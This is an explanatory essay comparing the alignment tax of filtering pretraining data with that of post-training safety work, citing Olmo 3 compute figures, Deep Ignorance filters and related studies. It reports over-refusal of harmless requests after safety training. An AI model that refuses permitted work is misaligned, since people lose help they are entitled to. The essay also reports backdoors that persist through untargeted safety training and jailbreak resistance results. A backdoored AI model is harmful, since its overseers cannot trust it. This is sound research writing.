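# Comparing the capability costs of safety interventions in pretraining data and in post-training

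## What an alignment tax is and at which stage of training it is paid

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the lost performance and extra resources that can come with making a large language model safer. The model may do worse on a mathematics test or refuse harmless questions, and the safety work takes computing time and staff. Developers train a model in stages and can make it safer at each one. For example, they can remove instructions for making weapons from the text it learns from, or later train it to refuse requests for them. The size of the tax depends partly on the stage at which they intervene.

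### How developers make a language model

The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes its training recipes in full, while most companies keep theirs private. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training. The figures below are for the "Think" version of the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). This version writes out its reasoning before it answers.

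Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The developer collects an enormous amount of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more likely. Olmo 3's pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other material. Safety measures at this stage mainly change the text. The developer can filter it by removing chosen documents or tokens, rewrite parts of it, or add synthetic documents, which are machine-written texts such as stories about AI systems that behave well.

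Midtraining continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. The term had no standard meaning until recently. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) offers a working definition of it as an intermediate phase that mixes some general pretraining text with more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. It is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than the fine-tuning that follows. Olmo 3 had 100 billion tokens of midtraining, then another 100 billion that included many long documents to teach it to handle long inputs, which together made up about 3.5% of all its training text up to that point. The proportion varies widely between models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a small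 open model, had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3.2 trillion in the later stages, or nearly 29% of the total. A developer can filter or add text in midtraining just as in pretraining, but has much less of it to process.

The model at this point is called the base model. It continues whatever text it receives and may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training includes every step that turns it into an assistant.

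Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict the answers. Olmo 3 used about 22 billion tokens of such answers. For safety, the developer can include harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmless requests that sound dangerous paired with helpful answers.

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called the preference model or reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer. The language model then produces answers of its own and is trained towards the kind that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.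 It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a built-in penalty for drifting far from the starting model. In both methods, the developer decides which answer counts as better, and can train for safety by instructing the raters, or the AI system that stands in for them, to prefer the harmless one.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A safety measure at this stage changes what earns a reward. The developer may add tasks that test for safe conduct, or withhold the reward when the model passes a programming test by tampering with it.

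*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours that went into Olmo 3. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one training chip. The shares in the table are calculated from these figures. The middle column covers only the final training of the 32-billion-parameter Think model. The right-hand column covers the whole Olmo 3 project in both model sizes, including experiments and failed runs, but leaves out the machine time for generating synthetic data.

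| Stage | Final training, 32B Think | Whole project with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 86% | 49% |
| Midtraining and long documents | 4.3% | 30% |
| SFT | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| DPO | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.9% | 17% |

The jump in the midtraining row, from 4.3% to 30%, is relevant to safety work with data. The institute used 97.5% of its compute for midtraining and choosing data mixes on development, and the rest on the final runs. To find out what a mix of text does to a model, developers have to train models on it. They have to test a safety filter or a batch of synthetic documents the same way, and the tests may use more compute than the final run.

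Reinforcement learning probably takes a larger share of training compute at companies that rely on it heavily than it did for Olmo 3. Even within the Olmo family, post-training the Think model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the version that answers directly, excluding the SFT that both share, according to Morrison and colleagues. Most of the energy went into generating the long practice answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that, when a fixed compute budget is divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to about 28% for one of 680 million. Those models are tiny by commercial standards, so it is hard to say how far the trend continues. Post-training Composer 1.5, a programming model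 from the software company Cursor, took more compute than pretraining its base model, according to Digital Applied, a vendor's blog and so a second-hand source.

### The definition and where it came from

An alignment tax is the capability, compute, money or time a developer gives up to make a model safer, compared with the same model without the safety measure. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry defines the term similarly broadly and notes that the word "tax" can mislead, since developers give up more than money. It describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum tax, where aligning the system destroys all of its usefulness.

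In practice researchers mostly measure the part that shows up on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a score:

*alignment tax = benchmark score without the safety measure − benchmark score with it*

If a model would have scored 70 on a science test without its safety training and scores 68 with it, the tax on that test is two points. The tax can differ from one test to the next, and it is negative when the safety measure improves the score.

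The idea of an alignment tax predates today's chatbots. EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry lists a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, titled "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time". Wiktionary's entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. In that talk, published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

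In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic measured the alignment tax. They wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and began with a very light intervention, a long prompt of fourteen example conversations placed before the user's text. They ran the same benchmarks with and without the prompt and compared the scores. The comparison was easy because the prompt didn't change the model itself, so removing it restored the original.

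The alignment tax is harder to calculate when the safety measure changes the training. For a post-training measure, the developer can go back to the saved base model and repeat the post-training without the safety part. A developer who has filtered the pretraining text has no saved model to go back to. The formula requires the score of a model trained on the unfiltered text, so the developer must either pretrain that second model, which at full size nearly doubles the largest item in the budget, or work with small models and extrapolate.

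Theoretical work on the tax tends to assume the post-training case as well. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, observes that the term had no mathematical definition and proposes one. It treats the model's internal state as a point in a space of many dimensions, in which one direction corresponds to safety and several others to capabilities such as reasoning. If *v* is the safety direction, as a vector of length one, and *P* is the projection onto the space that the capability directions span, the tax rate is

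*τ* = ‖*Pv*‖²

and lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the safety direction is at right angles to every capability, so a developer can push the model towards safety for free. At 1 it lies wholly inside the capability space, and no safety gain is possible without a change in capability. All of this rests on the assumption that safety and capabilities do correspond to straight directions. It also starts from a finished base model, which alignment then shifts by a limited amount. A change to the pretraining text alters the base model itself, and possibly the directions too, so Young's formula has no direct application there.

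Benchmark scores also leave out most of the financial costs to a developer. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, addressed this in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which separates three kinds of tax.

A performance tax is a loss in what the model can do. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety restrictions that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. For InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike roughly guessed that this was 5% to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is a delay in releasing the model. The alignment pipeline for GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time Leike wrote the essay, OpenAI could produce a fairly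 good model in three by reusing data and code. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date.

Leike's scheme has to be extended to cover pretraining. Leike compares performance with that of the unaligned pretrained model and counts delay only from when a pretrained model exists. If a developer postpones pretraining for two months to build a filter, Leike's wording excludes that delay, even though the product reaches customers two months late. If delay is instead counted from when the developer could first have begun training, all three kinds of alignment tax can arise in either pretraining or post-training. We can then distinguish a data-level tax, the alignment tax of changing the text in pretraining or midtraining, from a post-training tax, the alignment tax of safety work on the base model afterwards.

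### When each tax falls due

The two taxes differ most in their timing. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. About 47 of those days went into the base model and about nine into post-training. The developer had to settle the pretraining text before training began, using experiments on much smaller models. The assistant did not exist yet, so nobody could test how the finished version would respond to a dangerous request.

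Redoing pretraining therefore takes far more compute than revising post-training. After the first release, the institute continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. This took about 113,000 GPU-hours, around a tenth of what pretraining had used. If the institute had instead found that its pretraining filter removed too much chemistry, it could have repeated a run of over a million GPU-hours or tried to restore the chemistry through later training. Midtraining, which comes between the two stages, changes the text as pretraining does, but it took only about a day and a half for Olmo 3, so a developer can more easily repeat it. Revising post-training quickly also depends on already having the pipeline in place, and the first attempt can take much longer, as it did for GPT-3, where it took nine months.

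Developers usually build many models from one base model. The Allen Institute made Think, Instruct and experimental versions from the same base. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and for 18 months drew its performance gains from post-training alone. All of these models therefore inherited OpenAI's choices about the base model's pretraining data. A model can also inherit such choices from another company. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, through further pretraining on a code-heavy mix and then large-scale reinforcement learning.

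A developer pays to filter pretraining data once and can spread the expense over every model built on the resulting base model, whereas each of those models needs at least some post-training of its own. But those models also inherit the data-level tax. If the filter removed something useful, they all start without it, including models for customers who would have had a good use for it. Later training can also weaken what a model inherits, so a safety gain from pretraining does not necessarily last as long as the base model does.

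The EA Forum's entry credits Christiano with distinguishing two ways to deal with an alignment tax, which are to reduce it or to find ways to get it paid. Reducing it requires knowing whether changing the pretraining text or changing the post-training imposes a smaller tax for the same amount of safety. Without holding safety equal, a weak intervention at one stage will seem to impose a smaller tax than a thorough one at the other. Getting the tax paid raises the question of who would accept it at pretraining, when a developer must pay before there is a product to sell or a model to test, while competitors may decide not to pay at all.

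## How to put the two costs on one scale

A weak safety method tends to look less damaging to capabilities than a thorough one. A fair comparison therefore measures how much capability is lost under each method at the same level of safety, in a unit that applies to both.

### Matching the safety

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the alignment tax as the capability a model loses when a stated method brings it from a stated starting point to a safety target. The target consists of a test and a tolerated failure rate, such as complying with at most 5% of harmful requests. Fixing the target also makes models of different sizes comparable. Canale reanalysed public data on small text classifiers and found that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much compute.

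To compare a change in the pretraining text with a change in post-training, a developer would:

1. choose a safety test and a failure rate that both methods could reach;
2. train a baseline with neither safety measure, but with the same design, compute and ordinary post-training;
3. apply each method at several strengths, from light to heavy;
4. plot safety against capability for every resulting model;
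5. read off what each method gives up at the chosen level of safety.

Filtering pretraining data keeps the model from learning about a subject, while refusal training changes the model's answers without removing the knowledge. A test that counts refusals would therefore miss most of what filtering does. A better test might count how often the finished assistant answers dangerous questions correctly and usefully, since either method can lower that number.

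The third step takes much more compute in pretraining, because each strength of the intervention requires training a new model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did this with models of 521 million parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed between 3% and 50% of the training tokens and plotted each model's loss on medical text, which they wanted to be high, against its loss on biology text, which they wanted to be low. They could then compare two kinds of filter at the same medical loss. In post-training, a single run can supply many points, because the developer can save the model at intervals. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) compares SFT and DPO using six such checkpoints from each run. It measures side effects on a model's other values instead of lost capability, but the plot works the same way.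 For each method, the checkpoints that none of its other checkpoints beat on both axes form a Pareto frontier.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how matching can reverse a conclusion. Gupta, Shah and Zhang fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. They trained some versions on the prompts that had most often fooled the model and others on a random selection. The mixed versions also trained on an equal number of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The right-hand column gives the refusal rate on new harmless prompts of this kind.

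| Fine-tuning | Attack success rate | Refusal of harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Random prompts, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Hardest prompts, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Random prompts only | 3.1% | 78.6% |
| Hardest prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% |

The mixed version with the hardest prompts refuses 49% of harmless lookalikes, compared with 30% for the one with random prompts, but it is also safer, with an attack success rate of 5.1%. A straight line between the two random versions gives about 58% refusal at that attack success rate, so at matched safety the hardest prompts lead to refusals of harmless lookalikes that are about nine points lower. This estimate is rough because the line rests on only two points, and a real comparison would need several mixing ratios.

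### Why scores from separate papers do not subtract

Without these experiments, subtracting the benchmark loss in a paper on fine-tuning from the loss in a paper on filtering can give a misleading result, simply because the baselines differ. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs by the chip company Nvidia in which models of the same size, trained with the same budget, averaged 60.1, 57.0 or 53.2 on ten tasks depending on which public web collection they learned from. The models trained on DCLM scored 57.0, and those trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 53.2. Rathi and Radford filtered FineWeb-Edu, while Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to DCLM. The 3.8-point gap between those collections is about as large as the capability loss that Tice and colleagues set out to measure.

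Studies also start from models that differ in safety. Gupta and colleagues began with a model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, so their figures measure the capability lost in making that model safer still. A study that begins with a base model measures the loss from a lower level of safety, and the last few percentage points of safety may reduce capability more than the first few.

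The safety measures are not uniform either. Gupta and colleagues count harmful answers to jailbreaks, while Tice and colleagues count how often a model picks the worse of two actions in a short scenario. A ten-point improvement on one has no known equivalent on the other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a partial remedy for capabilities, using a large collection of existing results to place different benchmarks on a single scale. That scale helps with tracking progress over years, but a capability loss of one or two points could easily be smaller than the conversion error, and the method does not put the safety measures on a common scale.

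### Turning a loss of capability into compute

Even within one experiment, a point on a mathematics test and a point on a reading test may represent very different amounts of capability. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes training compute as a common unit for valuing techniques that improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a browser. The procedure estimates how much training compute the model would have needed to match its improved score without the technique, then divides that by the compute actually used. A result of 5 means that the technique raised the score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. For a safety measure that lowers the score, the same procedure gives a number below 1, and the shortfall from 1 is the compute-equivalent cost.

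For changes to the pretraining text, researchers usually start from the loss. This is the average, over all tokens in a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Loss falls slowly and regularly as training compute grows. In the simplest description, with *L* for loss and *C* for compute,

*L* ∝ *C*^(−α)

If the safer model has loss *L*ₛ and the baseline has loss *L*ᵦ after the same amount of training, the factor by which compute must rise to close the gap is

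(*L*ₛ / *L*ᵦ)^(1/α)

For example, if α is 0.05 and the safety measure raises the loss by 1%, the factor is 1.01 to the power 20, or about 1.22. The developer would then need about 22% more compute to match the baseline's loss, provided the safer model improves with compute at the same rate. Equivalently, the baseline could have matched the safer model with 82% of its compute, so the compute-equivalent cost is 18%. Both percentages describe the same gap, and a comparison must use the same one throughout. They are large because α is small, so doubling compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4%.

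This formula ignores irreducible loss. No model can predict text perfectly, because writers could often have chosen another word, so loss levels off at some floor above zero. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, kept the floor in their calculation. They were studying repeated documents, which have nothing to do with safety, but the method carries over. They fitted the curve

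*L* = 2.365 + 664,700 × *C*^(−0.317)

to six models trained without repetition, where 2.365 is the floor. The worst patterns of repetition raised the loss by about 2% to 4%, equivalent to wasting 19% to 33% of the compute.

The floor matters more as models improve. On this curve, undoing a 1% rise in loss takes about 16% more compute when the loss starts at 3.0, but about 39% more when it starts at 2.6. A developer who estimates α on small models and applies it to a large one will therefore tend to underestimate the extra compute needed. The floor is hard to locate, though. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn that six points are barely enough to fit a curve with three unknowns, and they treat their percentages as point estimates.

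Rathi and Radford trained a series of models on unfiltered text, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and plotted loss against compute on logarithmic axes. They joined neighbouring points with straight lines instead of fitting one formula to the whole curve, then found the compute at which the line reached the filtered model's loss. Dividing this by the filtered model's own compute gives the equivalent share. If a filtered model matches a baseline trained with 90% of its compute, the capability cost is 10%. The method works best when the filtered model's loss falls within the range of the unfiltered models' losses, since outside that range it has to extrapolate.

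The compute-equivalent cost also depends on the test text and on what replaces the removed documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applied a similar calculation to small models trained on Wikipedia. On general knowledge, a filter that removed biology articles had a cost of −10%, and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science had a cost of −15%. These costs were negative, meaning the models improved, because the paper kept total training constant and the filtered models trained on more history, culture and geography instead. On subjects close to biology, the same filters had costs of 7% and 67%. For either filter, an average over all subjects could be negative or positive, depending on how the subjects were weighted.

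Loss on web text is a poor measure of what post-training does to a model's abilities, because fine-tuning a model to answer questions changes how well it predicts web pages for unrelated reasons. The developer can instead use benchmark scores, as Davidson and colleagues do. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each doubling of pretraining compute adds three points to a test and that safety fine-tuning removes one and a half, or half a doubling. The safer model then matches a baseline trained with about 71% of the compute, so the compute-equivalent cost is 29%, in the same unit as the 18% above. For a strict comparison of the two stages, the developer should test both methods on the same benchmarks after post-training, and use loss only as an early estimate of the cost of the data intervention.

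A compute figure measured on one task and at one scale may not hold for others. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute for following instructions, more than a 130-fold increase for some other language tasks, and nothing for many more. Some improvements also help large models more than small ones, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. Safety taxes may also vary with scale.

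### A geometric theory of the trade-off

All these methods require training models and testing them. Young hopes to predict the tax beforehand from the safety and capability directions in the base model. The theory describes safety training as a shift of the model's state by a limited distance *B*. The limit comes from the penalty that RLHF and DPO impose for drifting away from the starting model. The safety gain, Δ*S*, is how far the shift goes in the safety direction, and the change in capability, Δ*C*, is how far it goes in the capability direction. With an angle θ between the two directions, the largest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is

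Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos θ + sin θ √(*B*² − Δ*C*²)

This equation describes a Pareto frontier. Take a budget of 1 and a cosine of −0.3, which means that safety and capability pull somewhat against each other. The equation then gives:

| Capability given up | Largest safety gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.954 |
| 0.1 | 0.979 |
| 0.2 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 1.000 |

A developer who insists on the full safety gain loses 0.3 of capability, but could get 0.954 of the gain without losing any capability. The part of the gain that requires no capability loss equals *B*√(1 − τ), where τ is Young's tax rate, here 0.3 squared, or 0.09. The entire loss comes from the last 5% of the gain. If real models behave this way, pushing a safety score to its maximum is a poor use of capability, and two methods compared at slightly different safety levels could seem to have very different taxes.

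The safety gain available without losing capability shrinks as more capabilities need protecting. With five capabilities at right angles to one another, each at a cosine of −0.3 to safety, τ rises to 0.45 and this gain falls to about 0.74. Young also divides τ into two parts. The first comes from real overlap between tasks, as when legitimate work and a weapon require the same chemistry, and it remains however large the model is. The second arises because a model with limited room has to store unrelated features in overlapping directions. For unrelated capabilities scattered at random, the second part is roughly their number divided by the number of dimensions, so 100 of them in a space of 4,096 dimensions would add only about 0.024. Researchers could test this by measuring the tax on each task across models of different sizes in the same family and seeing where it stops falling.

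The tax rate τ doesn't show whether safety and capability conflict, because squaring the cosine removes its sign. A cosine of +0.3 gives the same rate as −0.3, which is 0.09, even though at +0.3 the full safety shift would raise capability by 0.3. Young mistakenly describes an angle near zero as the hardest case, in which every safety gain brings an almost equal loss of capability. At an angle of zero, the frontier equation gives Δ*S* = Δ*C*, so safety and capability rise together. The loss occurs at an angle near 180 degrees. Young does derive a "negative tax" for situations where capability and safety help each other, and reporting the cosine with its sign would distinguish these from conflicts.

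Some evidence also weighs against representing safety by a single direction. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned two models on three ordinary tasks in turn while mixing in 500 examples meant to preserve their safety. The models either trained directly on safe answers or learned to reproduce the original model's output scores on the same examples, a method called distillation. On Mistral-7B, direct training gave a lower attack success rate than distillation, even though it rotated the model's refusal direction further from the original. On Llama-3-8B, most refusals survived after direct training even when the researchers deleted the refusal direction they had found. They looked at only one layer of each model, so this doesn't rule out a richer geometric account, and Young's theory does allow safety to occupy several dimensions.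 But these results make it hard to trust a prediction based on one measured angle.

The budget *B* is a distance from an already trained network, so the theory suits fine-tuning better than pretraining on filtered text. Young acknowledges that the analysis is local and that large changes may rotate the directions. A short midtraining phase might stay close enough to the original network for the theory to apply, but nobody has established this. The theory also concerns average behaviour, and Young expects the tax for resisting deliberate attacks to be higher.

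### Errors that mislead

Many experiments train each version of a model only once, but the result depends partly on the seed, a number that determines random choices such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper in the series mentioned above, compares eight seeds for models of 1.3 billion parameters and finds that benchmark accuracy varies greatly between them, even with the data in the same order. Fine-tuning results also vary between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), this variation was about twice the usual error bar of ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions.

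Averaging scores over many benchmarks reduces noise. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the average scores of three versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, although their scores on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. The three versions shared the first 90% of their training, so fully separate runs would probably differ more. Developers can usually repeat a fine-tuning run with several seeds, but repeating pretraining takes far more compute. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours on each model and trained each one once. As a substitute that takes little compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests measuring how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints of a single run. Published capability losses of a point or two from data interventions deserve more suspicion than post-training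 losses of the same size from repeated runs.

The choice of benchmarks can also bias the comparison against changes to pretraining data. The text in DCLM was chosen partly by how well models trained on it did on certain tests, and Tice and colleagues point out that four of their seven capability benchmarks were among those tests. Almost any addition to DCLM, whether or not it concerns safety, is likely to move the data away from the best mix for those tests, and the drop in scores then looks like an effect of the safety intervention. Training another copy of the model with the same amount of neutral synthetic text instead would show how much of the drop is due to the safety content. Benchmarks that played no part in choosing the data would also help.

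The capability loss most often left out of post-training comparisons is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and leaving it out makes safety methods look better than they are. Standard benchmarks contain few questions that sound dangerous, so a model can become useless to a nurse asking about overdoses without its score falling. On Mistral-7B, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that direct training on safe answers lowered the attack success rate by an average of 51.1 points relative to the original model, but raised refusals of harmless requests that sound suspicious by 53.4 points. Scores on the three ordinary tasks stayed similar, so a plot of safety against task scores would show almost no loss of capability. Distillation lowered attack success by only 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. Gupta and colleagues also found that training on jailbreaks alone raised refusals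 of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%, while the same amount of training on harmless prompts barely changed the refusal rate. Over-refusal should therefore be measured with its own benchmark and counted as a capability cost.

Finally, two models that match on a narrow safety test may differ widely outside it. Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents concern deception and power-seeking, whereas their post-training safety examples mostly concern dangerous requests and toxic language. They acknowledge that this "complicates direct comparisons" between the two stages, since a test of either risk favours the method aimed at it. Canale gives a sharper example using a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Training against the known trigger removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples, but at four of the five model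 sizes the backdoor survived safety training that did not target the trigger. A test without the trigger could have scored the two sets of models as equally safe. A comparison of filtering with fine-tuning should therefore match models on several risks, include prompts that neither method trained on, and repeat the tests after some benign fine-tuning, because customers will often fine-tune the model next.

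## What it costs to remove harmful text from pretraining data

Filtering pretraining data can have three drawbacks. Building and running the filter takes compute and labour. The filter removes some useful text along with the harmful text. And a model trained on little text about some kind of harm may be harder to train to avoid it later. Running the filter takes little compute or labour, but the other drawbacks depend heavily on what the developer wants to remove.

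### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, give an unusually detailed account of a safety filter. They wanted language models that know little about biological weapons, and trained several from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Every model had 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. The full version of their filter has four steps:

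1. Build a blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had linked to biological threats. After dropping terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers, the researchers had 6,178 left.
2. Search every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training data without further checks. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at this point.
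3. Send the remaining documents to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples. It estimates the probability that a document contains the unwanted knowledge, and the filter discards documents above a threshold.
4. Make up the lost text. The researchers repeated a little of what remained, so that every model still trained on 550 billion tokens.

The study compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more blocked terms, which removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it discarded 5.0% of documents. It replaced those with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

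Using the classifier in both stages took 0.83% as much compute as training the model, and the weak filter took 0.61%. About 70% of the larger amount went into preparation, mostly generating and labelling examples for the classifier, and 30% into scanning the text. Training a larger model would not require more preparation or more compute to scan each token, so the percentage should fall as models grow.

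These percentages count arithmetic operations, and the filter's share looks larger in machine time. The filter ran on 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the approximately 15,600 GPU-hours it took to train one model. Part of the difference probably comes from the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors and could run on cheaper machines.

The compute figures also exclude the cost of the labelled papers. These came from the makers of WMDP, a set of test questions about dangerous knowledge, who spent over $200,000 on their datasets and questions. The compute contract for all of the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining runs was $476,000. A developer filtering out another hazard, with no such collection available, might have to pay experts an amount comparable to what WMDP's makers spent before scanning any data.

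### What two filters removed, and what they left

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on the biology part of WMDP, whose questions cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. The multiple-choice version gives the model four options and leaves out 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The harder version uses a separate selection of the questions and never shows the model the options together. Instead, the researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on either version. The last column of the table averages four general tests, including MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects.

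| Filter in pretraining / midtraining | Threat questions, multiple choice | Threat questions, harder version | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist / blocklist (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist / classifier (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier / classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Classifier / blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

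On the harder version, the filtered models score at or near chance. Their averages on general tests range from half a point below the unfiltered model to nearly two points above it. These averages probably make filtering look better than it is, because the gains come almost entirely from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. The weak filter raised that score by seven points, and there is no obvious reason why removing virology text should do so. Without LAMBADA, the averages range from 0.8 points below the unfiltered model to 0.2 above.

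MMLU scores fell in all four filtered models, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The two that used the classifier in midtraining lost less than the two that used only the blocklist, as one would expect if the classifier keeps useful science that the blocklist would remove. MMLU also includes biology questions, so some of the drop may be lost knowledge of the subject the filters targeted. With one model per configuration, a real loss of about a point is as plausible as no loss.

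The filtered models resisted relearning the removed knowledge far better than models with post-training safeguards, even after fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related papers over 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text restored none of it. However, the filtered models could use dangerous information when a document in the prompt supplied it, so filtering gives little protection if the model can look up the same facts with a search tool.

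Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six classifiers on synthetic documents. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions on what to flag. Running it over the whole pretraining corpus was too expensive, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that was almost as accurate. They also had Sonnet check what the small model flagged, but this gave slightly worse results than not filtering at all, perhaps because real web pages differ from the synthetic documents in the test. A classifier's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to judge how good a filter is.

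The chosen filter lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, that is a third of the model's above-chance performance. Scores for prose, code, mathematics, MMLU, and ordinary chemistry and biology showed no significant drop. Stricter thresholds lowered chemistry and biology scores first. The *Deep Ignorance* filters removed 35% to 50% of above-chance performance in the multiple-choice version and at least 84% in the harder one. The Anthropic result is therefore good evidence that a mild filter does little harm to other capabilities, but it doesn't show how much harm would come from removing nearly all knowledge of the subject.

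Both teams trained the filtered and unfiltered models on equal amounts of text. Chen and colleagues drew replacements from a larger pool, and O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of their text. This makes the test fair but assumes that the developer has good text to spare.

### The useful text that goes with it

A cautious filter removes mostly harmless documents. On a test set that included web pages, the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist caught 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. The classifier's threshold matters just as much. *Deep Ignorance* set it at 0.0105, which removed even documents with about a 1% estimated chance of being dangerous. For another model, it set the threshold at 0.5, and the filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist alone removed.

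Removing harmful text mainly weakens the model on closely related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry in the small Wikipedia experiment described earlier. The loss may barely change the model's average score across subjects, but a hospital using the model would notice it.

One way to lose less useful text is to filter smaller pieces of it. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens, so a farming article that mentions salmonella in one sentence can stay in the training data without those few words. They tried two versions, loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with placeholders, so the model never reads them.

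In models of 521 million parameters, token filtering gave a lower biology loss than document filtering at the same medical loss. The effect of filtering on medical prediction grew with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the medical tokens removed predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

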